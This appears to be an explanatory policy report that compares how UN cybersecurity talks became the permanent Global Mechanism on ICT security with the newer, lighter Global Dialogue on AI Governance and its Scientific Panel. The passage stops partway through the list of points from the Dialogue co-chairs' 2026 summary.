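# The UN's Permanent Cybersecurity Mechanism as a Precedent for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

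## How did UN cybersecurity talks move from temporary groups to a permanent body?

The Global Mechanism is a permanent United Nations body where all member states discuss cybersecurity as it affects relations between them. It began work in March 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (AI Dialogue) is a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, a month after states had agreed on the Global Mechanism, and gave it a much lighter structure. Diplomats had by then argued about cybersecurity at the UN for 27 years, so those talks offer a precedent for how the AI talks may develop.

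### How the UN decides, and what it had agreed on cyber

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly uses resolutions to set up new bodies, give them a task and usually a deadline, and endorse what they produce. A resolution does not bind states as a treaty would. Draft resolutions on cybersecurity start in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Diplomats there call the subject "ICT security" (ICT stands for information and communications technologies).

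The Assembly can adopt a text by vote or by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. Its working groups on ICT security can use only consensus. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, observes that UN practice almost always treats consensus as unanimity, so one state can hold up a decision the majority wants. Some delegations insist that consensus gives no state a veto, but they have had little success in practice. This difference between the Assembly and its groups explains much of the history below, because a majority could create a new group over a minority's protests but could not make the group agree on anything.

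The groups agreed on what diplomats call the framework. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) lists its five pillars: a shared understanding of threats, a set of norms, the position that international law applies to what states do with ICTs, confidence-building measures (practical steps against misunderstanding, such as a directory of whom to contact in each government during an incident) and capacity-building (help for states that lack the skills or the money). The UN counts 11 norms, all of them voluntary, including one on the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. In the Assembly's standard wording, the norms set standards for behaviour but do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise permits, so a state does not break the law merely by ignoring a norm. The main dispute over the permanent body was whether voluntary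 norms were enough.

### Six expert groups and a split

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a draft resolution in the First Committee, according to *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, a running history on the digital diplomacy site Digital Watch. For the next twenty years the Assembly relied on Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), temporary groups that met in private and drew their members from a limited number of states. Six GGEs dealt with ICT security between 2004 and 2021. Four reached consensus reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021, but the first and fifth groups did not. The 11 norms came from the first three reports.

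Most states never sat in a GGE, yet in 2015 the Assembly called on all of them to be guided by a GGE report. Three years later it opened the talks to all member states but kept the expert format too. On 5 December 2018 it approved a Russian resolution for an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. On 22 December it approved an American resolution for a sixth GGE by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions. At least 64 of the Assembly's 193 members must have voted for both resolutions rather than siding with only one camp.

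The two groups then worked side by side on the same subject until 2021. Mráz and Filipová (2026), in *Regular Institutional Dialogue*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, report that the arrangement raised questions of coherence, efficiency and scarce resources, especially for smaller states. They do not quantify this burden, but a small mission in New York, where one diplomat may cover several committees, had to prepare for the OEWG's sessions and also keep track of what a closed group of experts was doing to the same framework. Digital Watch says more generally that most countries cannot attend a large number of groups, let alone contribute to them.

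Both groups reached consensus in 2021, so running them in parallel had not prevented substantive agreement. But the experience left many governments determined not to repeat it.

### Two plans for what should follow

In 2020, while both groups were still meeting, 40 states proposed ending the cycle of temporary mandates with a Programme of Action (PoA), a permanent UN platform to help states carry out the commitments they had already made. France was its most visible sponsor. The EU said it supported the plan because countries needed help applying the norms already agreed. On this view, states are short of trained people, national laws and response teams, and further rules would do little for a government that cannot yet apply the existing ones. The plan also had support well outside Europe, and Argentina, Egypt and South Korea all spoke for it early on. Its backers also tended to want a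 larger role for companies, technical experts and civil society.

Russia and Iran preferred another OEWG with a fixed term, and together with China, Cuba and others they wanted the talks to leave room for new norms and possibly binding obligations. They argued that if cyberspace differs enough from land and sea, existing law leaves gaps that voluntary norms fill poorly, and that a body devoted to implementation would lock in the rules as they stood. Most states see no need for a new treaty, and opponents expect that negotiating one would unsettle what states have already accepted. They also distrust the motives behind the proposal, since several governments calling for a treaty resist applying existing law, particularly humanitarian law.

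The two camps' written proposals were closer than their speeches. Each camp eventually put its plan to the Assembly in December 2022, France through the UN General Assembly's *Programme of action to advance responsible State behaviour* (2022), resolution 77/37, and Russia through the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2022), resolution 77/36. Both texts contain nearly the same sentence, to the effect that states could develop additional norms over time and might one day elaborate binding obligations, though the French version adds "if appropriate" at the end. A larger difference is that only the French text mentions international law, recalling that it applies to the use of ICTs.

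On 31 December 2020, before either of the parallel groups had reported, the General Assembly voted to create a second OEWG for 2021 to 2025. The First Committee had passed the draft by 104 votes to 50, with 20 abstentions. The new group was instructed to establish "regular institutional dialogue", the UN's term for a standing forum. It also had to act by consensus, a requirement repeated in the UN's *Report of the open-ended working group*, so any state could block a proposed successor.

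### Four rounds of negotiation, 2021–2025

Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired the second OEWG through eleven sessions. Mráz and Filipová group the sessions into four cycles, each ending with a negotiated report.

The first cycle, from December 2021 to July 2022, began with a deadlock. At an organisational session in June 2021, delegations had failed to adopt a programme of work because they disagreed about the role of stakeholders, the UN's term for companies, civil society organisations, academics and technical bodies. States had kept most stakeholders out of the first OEWG's formal sessions, and adopting the programme would have made it harder to reopen the question. In 2022, delegations accepted Gafoor's compromise, which let any state object to an organisation but asked states to use that right with care and, if willing, explain their objections. On the future body,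 governments mostly just stated their positions, and India and Pakistan declined to endorse either label. The group's July 2022 report contained no agreed feature of the successor, but Japan's suggestion that periodic reviews could let a permanent body adapt lasted beyond the first cycle.

Five months later, on 7 December 2022, the UN General Assembly adopted both camps' resolutions at a single meeting. The French resolution passed by 156 votes to 7 with 14 abstentions, and the Russian one by 112 to 52 with 8 abstentions. This time at least 75 states must have supported both. Either side could win a vote to create its own body but could not use a vote to block the other's, so a return to two tracks was a real possibility.

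In the French resolution, the UN General Assembly welcomed the PoA proposal and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views on the PoA's scope, structure and content, and on how to set it up, "including at an international conference". Mráz and Filipová write that the Assembly decided to hold a conference in 2026 to establish the PoA, but the resolution contains no such decision. In the Russian resolution, the Assembly recommended that states work out all proposals inside the OEWG. Neither resolution provided for a separate PoA process after 2025, but people were worried because the Secretary-General now had to report on the PoA and a conference was under discussion.

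Concern about parallel processes dominated the second cycle, from March to July 2023. Russia, Ireland, South Africa, India and Nicaragua, which agree on little else in this field, all warned against parallel processes or called for a single one. Brazil, Viet Nam and Ghana described the features they wanted without tying them to either plan. Russia, which had first asked for a time-limited group, now supported a permanent mechanism. The July 2023 report recorded the first real agreement, which was that there would be a single, permanent and flexible track, led by states and reporting to the First Committee. Russia's side had given up the fixed term, and the PoA's backers had in effect accepted that the OEWG would have to agree on their platform by consensus.

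The UN General Assembly wrote both concessions into resolution 78/16, *Programme of action to advance responsible State behaviour* (2023), which it adopted on 4 December 2023 by 161 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly decided that a permanent, inclusive and action-oriented mechanism would follow the OEWG no later than 2026, but it tied the mechanism's scope, structure, content and modalities to whatever the OEWG agreed by consensus. The nine states that voted against the resolution could therefore still block the design. The sponsors presumably accepted this because they judged that a platform for universal commitments would be worth little without Russia. They did get a deadline, which gave them some assurance that the talks would not lapse or start again under another temporary mandate.

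The third cycle, from December 2023 to July 2024, produced most of the design, helped by Gafoor's method. He circulated guiding questions in November 2023 and again in February 2024, and discussion moved to what the future body should do, how many layers it should have, how often it should meet and how it should make decisions. Delegations could answer these questions without defending a particular name for the body. The Secretary-General's report, which the French resolution had commissioned and which drew on the views of about 40 states, supplied common headings for the answers. Gafoor also took the easy matters first, securing the guiding principles in 2023 and leaving the subjects of the working groups until last.

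Mráz and Filipová give this method a good deal of credit, and it probably does explain the details of the plan. It explains less about why states chose a single permanent track. They had settled on that by July 2023, months before the guiding questions went out, and the intervening change was the pair of votes in December 2022.

In June 2024, Mráz, Kastelic and Persi Paoli (2024) reported broad agreement on the body's general purpose and guiding principles in *Towards a regular institutional dialogue on international ICT security*, a background paper for a workshop of diplomats. States had not yet settled the body's name, its priorities or the order in which it should address them. The paper's authors suggested that states define the functions first and then choose a structure and a name to fit, but states largely did the reverse. In July 2024 they adopted a set of agreed elements, known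 as Annex C, for an "Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism". The name combined "open-ended", for those who had wanted another OEWG, with "action-oriented", for supporters of the PoA. The annex fixed the body's place under the General Assembly, its cycle of meetings and reviews, and the rule that it would decide everything by consensus, but left the substance of its work vague. Mráz and Filipová call the result "architecture-first" and concede that the ambiguity helped make agreement possible.

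Three disputes remained for the last cycle of talks, which ended in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes how the final session dealt with them. The hardest concerned the thematic groups, the smaller bodies in which experts would do the detailed work. Gafoor's draft had three: resilience and security measures, international law, and capacity-building. The United States opposed the law group because some states had said they would use it to pursue binding obligations, and the EU argued that separating law from the other pillars would lead to incoherent results. Nigeria (for the African Group), Egypt, Brazil, Colombia and Russia wanted to keep it. Gafoor dropped the law group and reorganised the rest into two, one on specific challenges and one on capacity-building. In the Stimson Center's judgement, objectors had in effect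 vetoed a group that many countries wanted, and the final report was far shorter and less ambitious than its first draft.

A paper from Canada and Chile, backed by 42 states, proposed that the mechanism be able to overrule objections to stakeholders' participation by majority vote. Russia, China, Iran, the African Group and the Arab Group, among others, defended the existing right to object. The right was kept, and Gafoor added a consultation period in which the chair tries to persuade the objecting state to change its position.

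Delegations settled the mechanism's name last. France wanted the words "advance responsible state behaviour" and Russia and Iran resisted, so the delegations used both sides' language. The full title opens with "Global Mechanism on developments in the field of ICTs", then mentions international security, and closes with "advancing responsible State behaviour in the use of ICTs". It is close to the title of the Russian resolution of December 2022 followed by the title of the French one from the same month.

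The group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. Gafoor then asked delegations to support one short, procedural resolution and not to reopen the agreement with competing drafts. The UN General Assembly endorsed the report in *Open-ended working group on security of and in the use of information* (2025), resolution 80/16, and asked the Secretary-General to get the Global Mechanism running in 2026. It adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 December 2025, after dividing over the choice of forum in 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2023.

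### What each plan contributed

Mráz and Filipová trace the Global Mechanism's periodic review and its emphasis on carrying out existing commitments to the PoA. The idea of a permanent body also came first from the PoA, though Belarus and a group of other states later proposed a permanent OEWG. The mechanism's membership for every state, plenary sessions, firm government control and right to object to stakeholders came from the OEWG.

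Some features came from more than one proposal. The Stimson Center traces the thematic groups to the PoA, but Cuba and the Arab Group had also asked for subsidiary bodies within a single process. Both plans called for consensus, and even the French resolution of 2022 described the future body as consensus-driven. States had long disagreed over new rules, and the agreed functions include both implementing the framework and developing it further, without ranking them. Neither the proposals for a detailed review of how each state applies the framework nor those for a specific mandate to negotiate binding obligations won consensus.

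## What did the 2025 report set up, and how has it worked so far?

Two short annexes contain nearly all of the Global Mechanism's rules. Annex C, from a United Nations progress report of July 2024, covers the mechanism's functions, meetings and decision-making. Annex I, from the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), adds the thematic groups and the rules for stakeholders.

### Meetings, chairs and decisions

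The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs is the mechanism's secretariat, and formal meetings take place in New York. A plenary of all member states meets once a year for at least a week, discusses the five pillars of the framework and makes the decisions. The two thematic groups, one on security challenges and one on capacity-building, share another week of meetings each year. Every fifth year, states hold a review conference to assess how the mechanism is working, set its direction for the next four years and, if they wish, change its rules.

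These meetings follow a five-year cycle of two two-year periods and a review year. States elect a separate chair for each part of the cycle, so three people will have led the mechanism by the end of 2030.

| Years | Chair | Regular meetings | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Egriselda López (El Salvador) | Two plenary weeks and two thematic-group weeks | 20 |
| 2028–29 | Not yet elected | Two plenary weeks and two thematic-group weeks | 20 |
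| 2030 | Not yet elected | Review conference | 5, if it lasts a week |

The mechanism meets for ten days a year for four years. The annexes set no length for the review conference, but a one-week conference would bring the five-year total to 45 days. That is modest compared with the OEWG, which held three week-long formal sessions in its last eight months alone. The mechanism has one formal week a year, because the thematic groups meet in hybrid format and the UN treats hybrid meetings as informal. The chair can call extra meetings between sessions after consulting states.

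The consensus rule covers every decision, including changes to the mechanism's own rules. At the mechanism's first meeting, in March 2026, Mexico argued that consensus should not work as a veto on discussions and agreements, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Iran had already called any departure from consensus unacceptable in its statement in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025), a collection of what governments said when they adopted the final report.

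### From a thematic group to the plenary

Suppose a delegation wants the mechanism to recommend that every state hold a yearly exercise for ransomware attacks on hospitals. The delegation would probably raise the idea first in the thematic group on security challenges. Under Annex I of the report, all of which the UN General Assembly endorsed, the chair sends out guiding questions before the group meets. Experts from a pool nominated by states then brief the delegations, which discuss the idea.

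The group cannot adopt anything itself, but its co-facilitators, the diplomats who run it, can write a draft recommendation and send it to the next plenary "in consultation with States". Annex I leaves unclear whether consultation requires consent, so a state could argue that its objection should stop a draft from going forward. In the plenary, the chair can propose the recommendation for adoption at any time during the session, and it fails if even one state formally objects.

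The delegation could then soften the text and try again, at the same session or a year later. It could also seek a majority vote in the General Assembly, but that would bring back the contests that states created the mechanism to end.

A state that opposes the proposal may also be able to block it earlier. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that in March 2026, Iran and Russia maintained that the groups' topics also need consensus. Russia added that states must agree case by case before an outside expert gives a briefing. Brazil worried that the groups would hold discussions without producing results unless states defined how the plenary should receive their work, and proposed a short formal segment for decisions at the groups' meetings. Colombia wanted the groups to separate recommendations that have consensus from those still under discussion,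 and Senegal wanted reports to record disagreements. Colombia's and Senegal's proposals would not get a blocked recommendation adopted, but they would leave a record of it. The March session did not settle any of these issues.

### How an organisation applies to take part

Non-governmental organisations that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council need only tell the secretariat that they want to attend. Other organisations, including most companies and universities, must apply during a yearly window and describe their purpose and relevant work. If no state objects, an applicant is accredited for the rest of the five-year cycle. It may attend plenaries and review conferences and speak in a session set aside for stakeholders. It may also speak after states have finished, if there is time and the chair agrees.

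A single state can stop an application by objecting. It has to inform the chair but does not have to give a reason. The chair then consults informally for up to three months and reports on the consultations at the next plenary, where states can discuss the case. After that, the chair may propose admitting the organisation despite the objection, but only "if there is consensus to do so", which requires the objecting state to give way. If it refuses, the chair keeps consulting. Annex I does not bar the organisation from reapplying the following year, or the state from objecting again.

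The procedure differs only a little from the one states accepted in 2022. Mráz and Filipová note that the OEWG's chair could share a state's reasons with other governments on request, whereas the mechanism's chair must circulate any reasons to everyone. The three-month limit and the discussion in plenary are also new.

In the first test of these steps, states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied in 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, an analysis from an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy. Many of the 50 had contributed to UN cyber talks for years. López consulted the objecting states, but none changed its position. At the July plenary, some governments complained that the objections cut them off from expertise. Others answered that the agreed rules allow objections and that objections help keep the discussions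 from becoming politicised. This one round suggests that the added steps make objections more visible without making them less effective.

States also disagree about whether the accreditation rules cover the thematic groups. Annex I requires accreditation for plenaries and review conferences, and describes the groups as including technical experts and other stakeholders. Canada and like-minded states conclude that the wider stakeholder community can join the groups' discussions throughout. Iran says the rules apply there too. If Canada's reading prevails, an organisation blocked from the plenary could still contribute to a group, for example as an expert nominated by a friendly government. EU Cyber Direct already describes the system as two-tiered, with open groups and a closed plenary, which assumes Canada's reading will prevail.

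The chair must also hold less formal consultative meetings between sessions, open to all interested stakeholders. At one on 17 July, APC, an international network of civil society organisations, offered to help governments apply the norms (APC, 2026). Organisations can address the chair at these meetings, but not the delegations that negotiate.

### What states gave up in July 2025

The most visible cut in the final round was the third thematic group, on international law. Egypt called its omission "very alarming", and El Salvador warned that discussions in one group covering all five pillars could become too general. The Arab Group intends to raise the issue again at the review conference and to request a round table on international law in the meantime. Under Annex I, round tables and additional thematic groups both require consensus. A sympathetic chair could instead call a meeting between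 sessions, which requires only consultation under Annex C.

The report's section on law also lost detail. Australia regretted that it did not mention human rights law and that the final text dropped a reference to a 2024 Red Cross and Red Crescent conference resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. El Salvador regretted the absence of a passage saying that a cyber operation could count as a use of force when its scale and effects match those of conventional means.

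Developing countries had hoped for both a thematic group on capacity-building and money. They got the group, but on money they got only an agreement to keep discussing a UN voluntary fund. Tunisia, speaking for the Arab Group, said talk of capacity-building was hollow without funding commitments, and Egypt warned that the group would fall short of its potential without predictable resources.

The mechanism is also weak at checking what states do. Governments did not finish a voluntary checklist of practical steps for applying the 11 norms, such as legally protecting researchers who look for security flaws. Even a finished checklist would leave each state to organise its own efforts. The review conference will examine the mechanism's performance, but no part of the mechanism is responsible for checking whether a particular government follows the framework.

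Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) criticised the deal under the heading "Consensus at what cost?". The organisation, which works on human rights and digital policy, suspected that states had agreed so early on the final day because the text was a lowest common denominator. It objected that states could still veto stakeholders, and feared there would be too many plenaries, groups and round tables for small delegations to follow. It also blamed governments that support existing law for not insisting on stronger language, and thought this left room for a treaty that could weaken human rights protections.

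Parts of this criticism are too strong. Global Partners Digital wrote that the chair had removed earlier agreed language on the applicability of international law, but the adopted report still affirms that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies. States had already written the opening for binding obligations into Annex C a year earlier. The regular calendar is short, so any sprawl would have to come from optional meetings. The criticism about stakeholders is much better supported, given what happened to the 50 applicants.

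Governments that defended the deal pointed to what might have happened if the talks had failed. Egypt said it was "deeply disappointed" on several points but joined the consensus mainly to avoid a gap or rival initiatives. Brazil had wanted both the law group and stronger rights for stakeholders, but considered the move to a single permanent forum more important. On the last day, Gafoor warned delegates against reopening the text because each addition would upset the balance between them, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

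The states that accepted the deal had reason to fear rival forums after the competing votes of 2018 and 2022. Refusing it would not have removed the veto over stakeholders, which already existed in the OEWG, and Global Partners Digital acknowledged that supporters had to fight to keep even the existing rules. The deal's main drawback was therefore that states failed to win improvements. On that basis, the single forum was probably worth accepting in 2025.

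Those improvements will be hard to win later, however. The review conference can amend the rules only by consensus, so any state that prefers the current rules can block changes. The thematic groups are an exception because their mandate ends at the first review conference, which must decide how many groups to have and what they should cover. Supporters of a law group could refuse to renew the other groups unless one is added, but they would risk losing the capacity-building group, which many of them value most.

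### The first year

The mechanism met for the first time on 30 March 2026 to elect its chair and organise its work. Latin American and Caribbean states had nominated López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. On 13 March the Office for Disarmament Affairs had written to all governments proposing her election, and none objected by the deadline.

Russia spoke before the election to object to that letter. It argued that no resolution authorised the Office to seek approval in this way, and that doing so had in effect deprived other states of the chance to propose a candidate. It said that in earlier UN cyber groups, consultations on a chair had continued until the chair was approved. Russia did not oppose López herself, and states elected her by acclamation.

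States argued longer over how to choose the co-facilitators. López proposed to choose two for each group, one from a developed and one from a developing country, after consulting widely. The EU, Japan, Nigeria and many others supported her, and Egypt and Senegal warned that delay would waste the months before the next session. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Belarus and Nicaragua wanted states to approve the names by consensus. Russia also thought that an equal split favoured developed countries, which make up less than a fifth of the UN's members. Iran pointed out that states had removed a provision in an early OEWG draft that let the chair appoint the facilitators.

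The session could not agree on an agenda for July either. Iran and Russia wanted one item to follow the wording of paragraph 9 of Annex C more closely. That paragraph lists the mechanism's functions and mentions the possibility of binding obligations. The EU and Canada replied that the draft already cited the relevant documents and that singling out one paragraph would amount to renegotiation. The United States preferred to leave the agenda to the July plenary.

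States adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection on 20 July, the opening day of the first plenary, which should spare them another argument over the agenda next year. By then López had also confirmed her four co-facilitators, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*: Australia and Egypt for the group on security challenges, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the one on capacity-building. Most delegations that spoke on the matter welcomed them, but some, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, still wanted an election or explicit approval by all states.

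The outcome shows a limit to the veto. A state can block a decision that the chair puts to the plenary, but López treated the appointments as hers to make. Her opponents could have made the groups' work difficult, but so far they have mostly just objected. The limit also explains why Russia insists that procedural choices count as decisions of the member states.

Delegations spent the rest of the week on the five pillars and a dialogue with stakeholders. Several called ransomware the most acute threat, with Ireland and Tonga citing attacks they had suffered in 2021 and 2023. Others raised undersea cables, spyware and governments' use of criminal groups as proxies. Some participants wanted the thematic groups to turn this list into practical work and connect it with capacity-building. The plenary closed on 24 July with remarks by López. UNIDIR's outline of the week shows no item for adopting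 a substantive report.

EU Cyber Direct suggests that permanence may have a drawback, because the OEWG's expiring mandates pushed states to agree on texts and a permanent body has to find that pressure elsewhere. It also sees a benefit, since diplomats no longer spend time arguing over a successor. One plenary is too little evidence to tell which effect will be larger, especially since the thematic groups had not yet met and so had no recommendations to send it.

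The groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Both will start with critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. The first will look at emerging threats to it, and the second at the basic capacities that states need to protect it. Several Western governments asked for this subject in March, and the interface think-tank paper *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* also proposed it for the first group's first two years. On 31 August, López sent governments a proposal for the meetings, followed by letters about the pool of experts in September and the guiding questions in November. Any draft recommendation from December will go to the 2027 plenary.

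## What is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and what has it done so far?

The AI Dialogue went from a proposal to a General Assembly mandate in less than a year, much faster than the cyber body, but states agreed to far less.

### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In September 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended creating a scientific panel, similar to the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the present arrangement to the advisory body's report. World leaders accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September. Spain and Costa Rica then led many more months of negotiation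 over the details.

The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* changed a good deal in negotiations over the summer of 2025.

| Subject | June draft | July draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Only describes the Compact as non-military | Excluded from the work of both bodies | As in July |
| Agreed text on AI governance | A chapter in the review of the Compact | A declaration negotiated by governments | "Common understandings" reached in consultations |
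| Review of the two bodies | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Governments' nominations to the panel | Receive due consideration, as do others | Not mentioned | Receive due consideration |

Under the June wording, a government could have argued that the AI Dialogue was allowed to discuss military AI, but the final text excludes the subject. CSIS takes the exclusion as a sign that states prefer to keep military uses in separate security forums.

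The United Nations draft of July went furthest towards a negotiated outcome. Under it, the diplomats in charge of reviewing the Compact would have held "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", which companies and other stakeholders could then have endorsed. By August the text no longer included the declaration or the word "negotiations", although governments are still supposed to reach some form of agreement.

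The UN General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The United States forced a vote on a different resolution at the same meeting but not on this one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025). Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, warned against mistaking the group's flexibility for a retreat from its priorities, above all capacity-building.

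### What the resolution provides

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) runs to four pages. In paragraph 4 the Assembly created the AI Dialogue as a platform to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The stated aim is for AI to contribute to the UN's development goals and to closing digital divides. The paragraph lists seven subjects:

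- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in countries' capacity
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI
- compatibility between different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Under paragraph 5, the AI Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, compared with ten days a year for the Global Mechanism. It alternates between Geneva and New York and takes place alongside an existing UN event. Paragraph 6 schedules the 2026 session alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and the 2027 session alongside a UN forum on science and technology.

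The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Under paragraph 7, the co-chairs choose the main topics and draft a summary, and the Assembly did not give other governments a say over either.

Stakeholders have much easier access to the AI Dialogue than to the cyber body. Paragraph 4 of the resolution opens the Dialogue to "all relevant stakeholders", and paragraph 5 makes the plenary a meeting of governments and stakeholders. The resolution sets out no accreditation procedure and gives no state a right to object to an organisation. It also does not define "relevant", which leaves the organisers some discretion.

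The AI Dialogue has no budget of its own. Paragraph 10 asks the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", and paragraph 11 encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, for instance to pay for travel from developing countries. Donations must be public. According to a press notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies share the secretariat's work.

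The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or institution. Each year the Panel writes a report, based on existing research, on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and presents it at the AI Dialogue. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel's co-chairs also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The resolution does not require the AI Dialogue to respond to the report, and it does not let the AI Dialogue commission research from the Panel.

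Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" decide during the high-level review of the Compact, at the session that opens in September 2027, whether to continue the terms of both bodies. People disagree about what happens if it makes no decision. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that participants at a Brookings Institution meeting believed the AI Dialogue had a mandate for only one more session. The resolution does name venues only for 2026 and 2027. But paragraph 5 says "annually" and gives no end date, so the more natural reading is that the sessions continue unless the Assembly decides otherwise.

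### What the AI Dialogue cannot do

The AI Dialogue cannot adopt decisions or recommendations because no paragraph gives it that power. The only document a session must produce is the summary under paragraph 7, which the co-chairs issue in their own name.

The Dialogue cannot negotiate rules either, since paragraph 4 only provides for discussion. Paragraph 8 comes closest to negotiation, instructing the co-chairs of the 2027 session to hold consultations among governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas". Any such understandings will be a non-binding input to the Compact review. The paragraph does not specify whether agreement requires every government's consent.

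The resolution's preamble excludes military AI from the agenda. Paragraph 1 allows the Panel to set up working groups, but the resolution does not allow the AI Dialogue to do the same, so the Dialogue has no smaller body to develop a proposal between sessions. The resolution also gives the Dialogue no role in checking what governments or companies do. Under paragraph 12, only the Assembly can extend or expand the Dialogue's mandate.

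### Where governments stand

The United States let the resolution pass, but within a month it openly opposed the project. Axios (2025) reported that on 24 September 2025, the day before the AI Dialogue's ceremonial launch in New York, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". US officials stayed away from the launch, though Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS explains that the Trump administration thinks international governance slows innovation and gives China a chance to gain influence, and would rather set standards in practice by exporting American technology.

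In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert nominated by Russia. The other 72 member states did not vote. The US representative called both the Panel and the AI Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly has never held a recorded vote on the AI Dialogue itself.

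Kratsios repeated a week later that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI (SpaceDaily, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In June a State Department official took a slightly softer line, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In July the United States sent White House adviser Katie Strickland to speak in Geneva. She urged governments to adopt AI widely and treat industry as a full partner, according to *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, a participant's account (Richardson, 2026). The United States has thus ruled out giving the UN authority over AI, but it still takes part in UN meetings on the subject.

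China supports the AI Dialogue. Its ambassador in Geneva called for the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, with a focus on capacity-building, and said countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to a speech summary in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China is also building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 16 July, nine days after the Geneva session closed, 29 countries including China signed its founding agreement, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Speakers at the Brookings meeting noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and thought the new organisation offered few clear commitments.

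Developing countries mostly want access to the technology, help in building skills and infrastructure, and a real part in writing any rules. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China in February, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" and regretted that a vote had taken place. Governments disagree more about human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an assessment by three academics on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compared the statements governments made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so the bloc's omission does not reflect the position of all its members.

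### The first session, Geneva, July 2026

The first co-chairs were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, who by then was also chairing the Global Mechanism. They spent about six months consulting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as the top priority, and that most other groups put safety first.

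The session took place on 6 and 7 July. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, delegations came from 163 countries, and more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

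The co-chairs had grouped the seven subjects into four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. A closing segment, called "Dialogue of Dialogues", covered how to connect the many existing AI initiatives.

The Panel, co-chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report. The report warns that safeguards, including methods for controlling AI agents, are falling behind capabilities. It estimates that the length of software tasks agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. It also says that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late once the evidence is clear. Computing power is highly concentrated, with about 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China. The co-chairs declined to recommend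 policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work.

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
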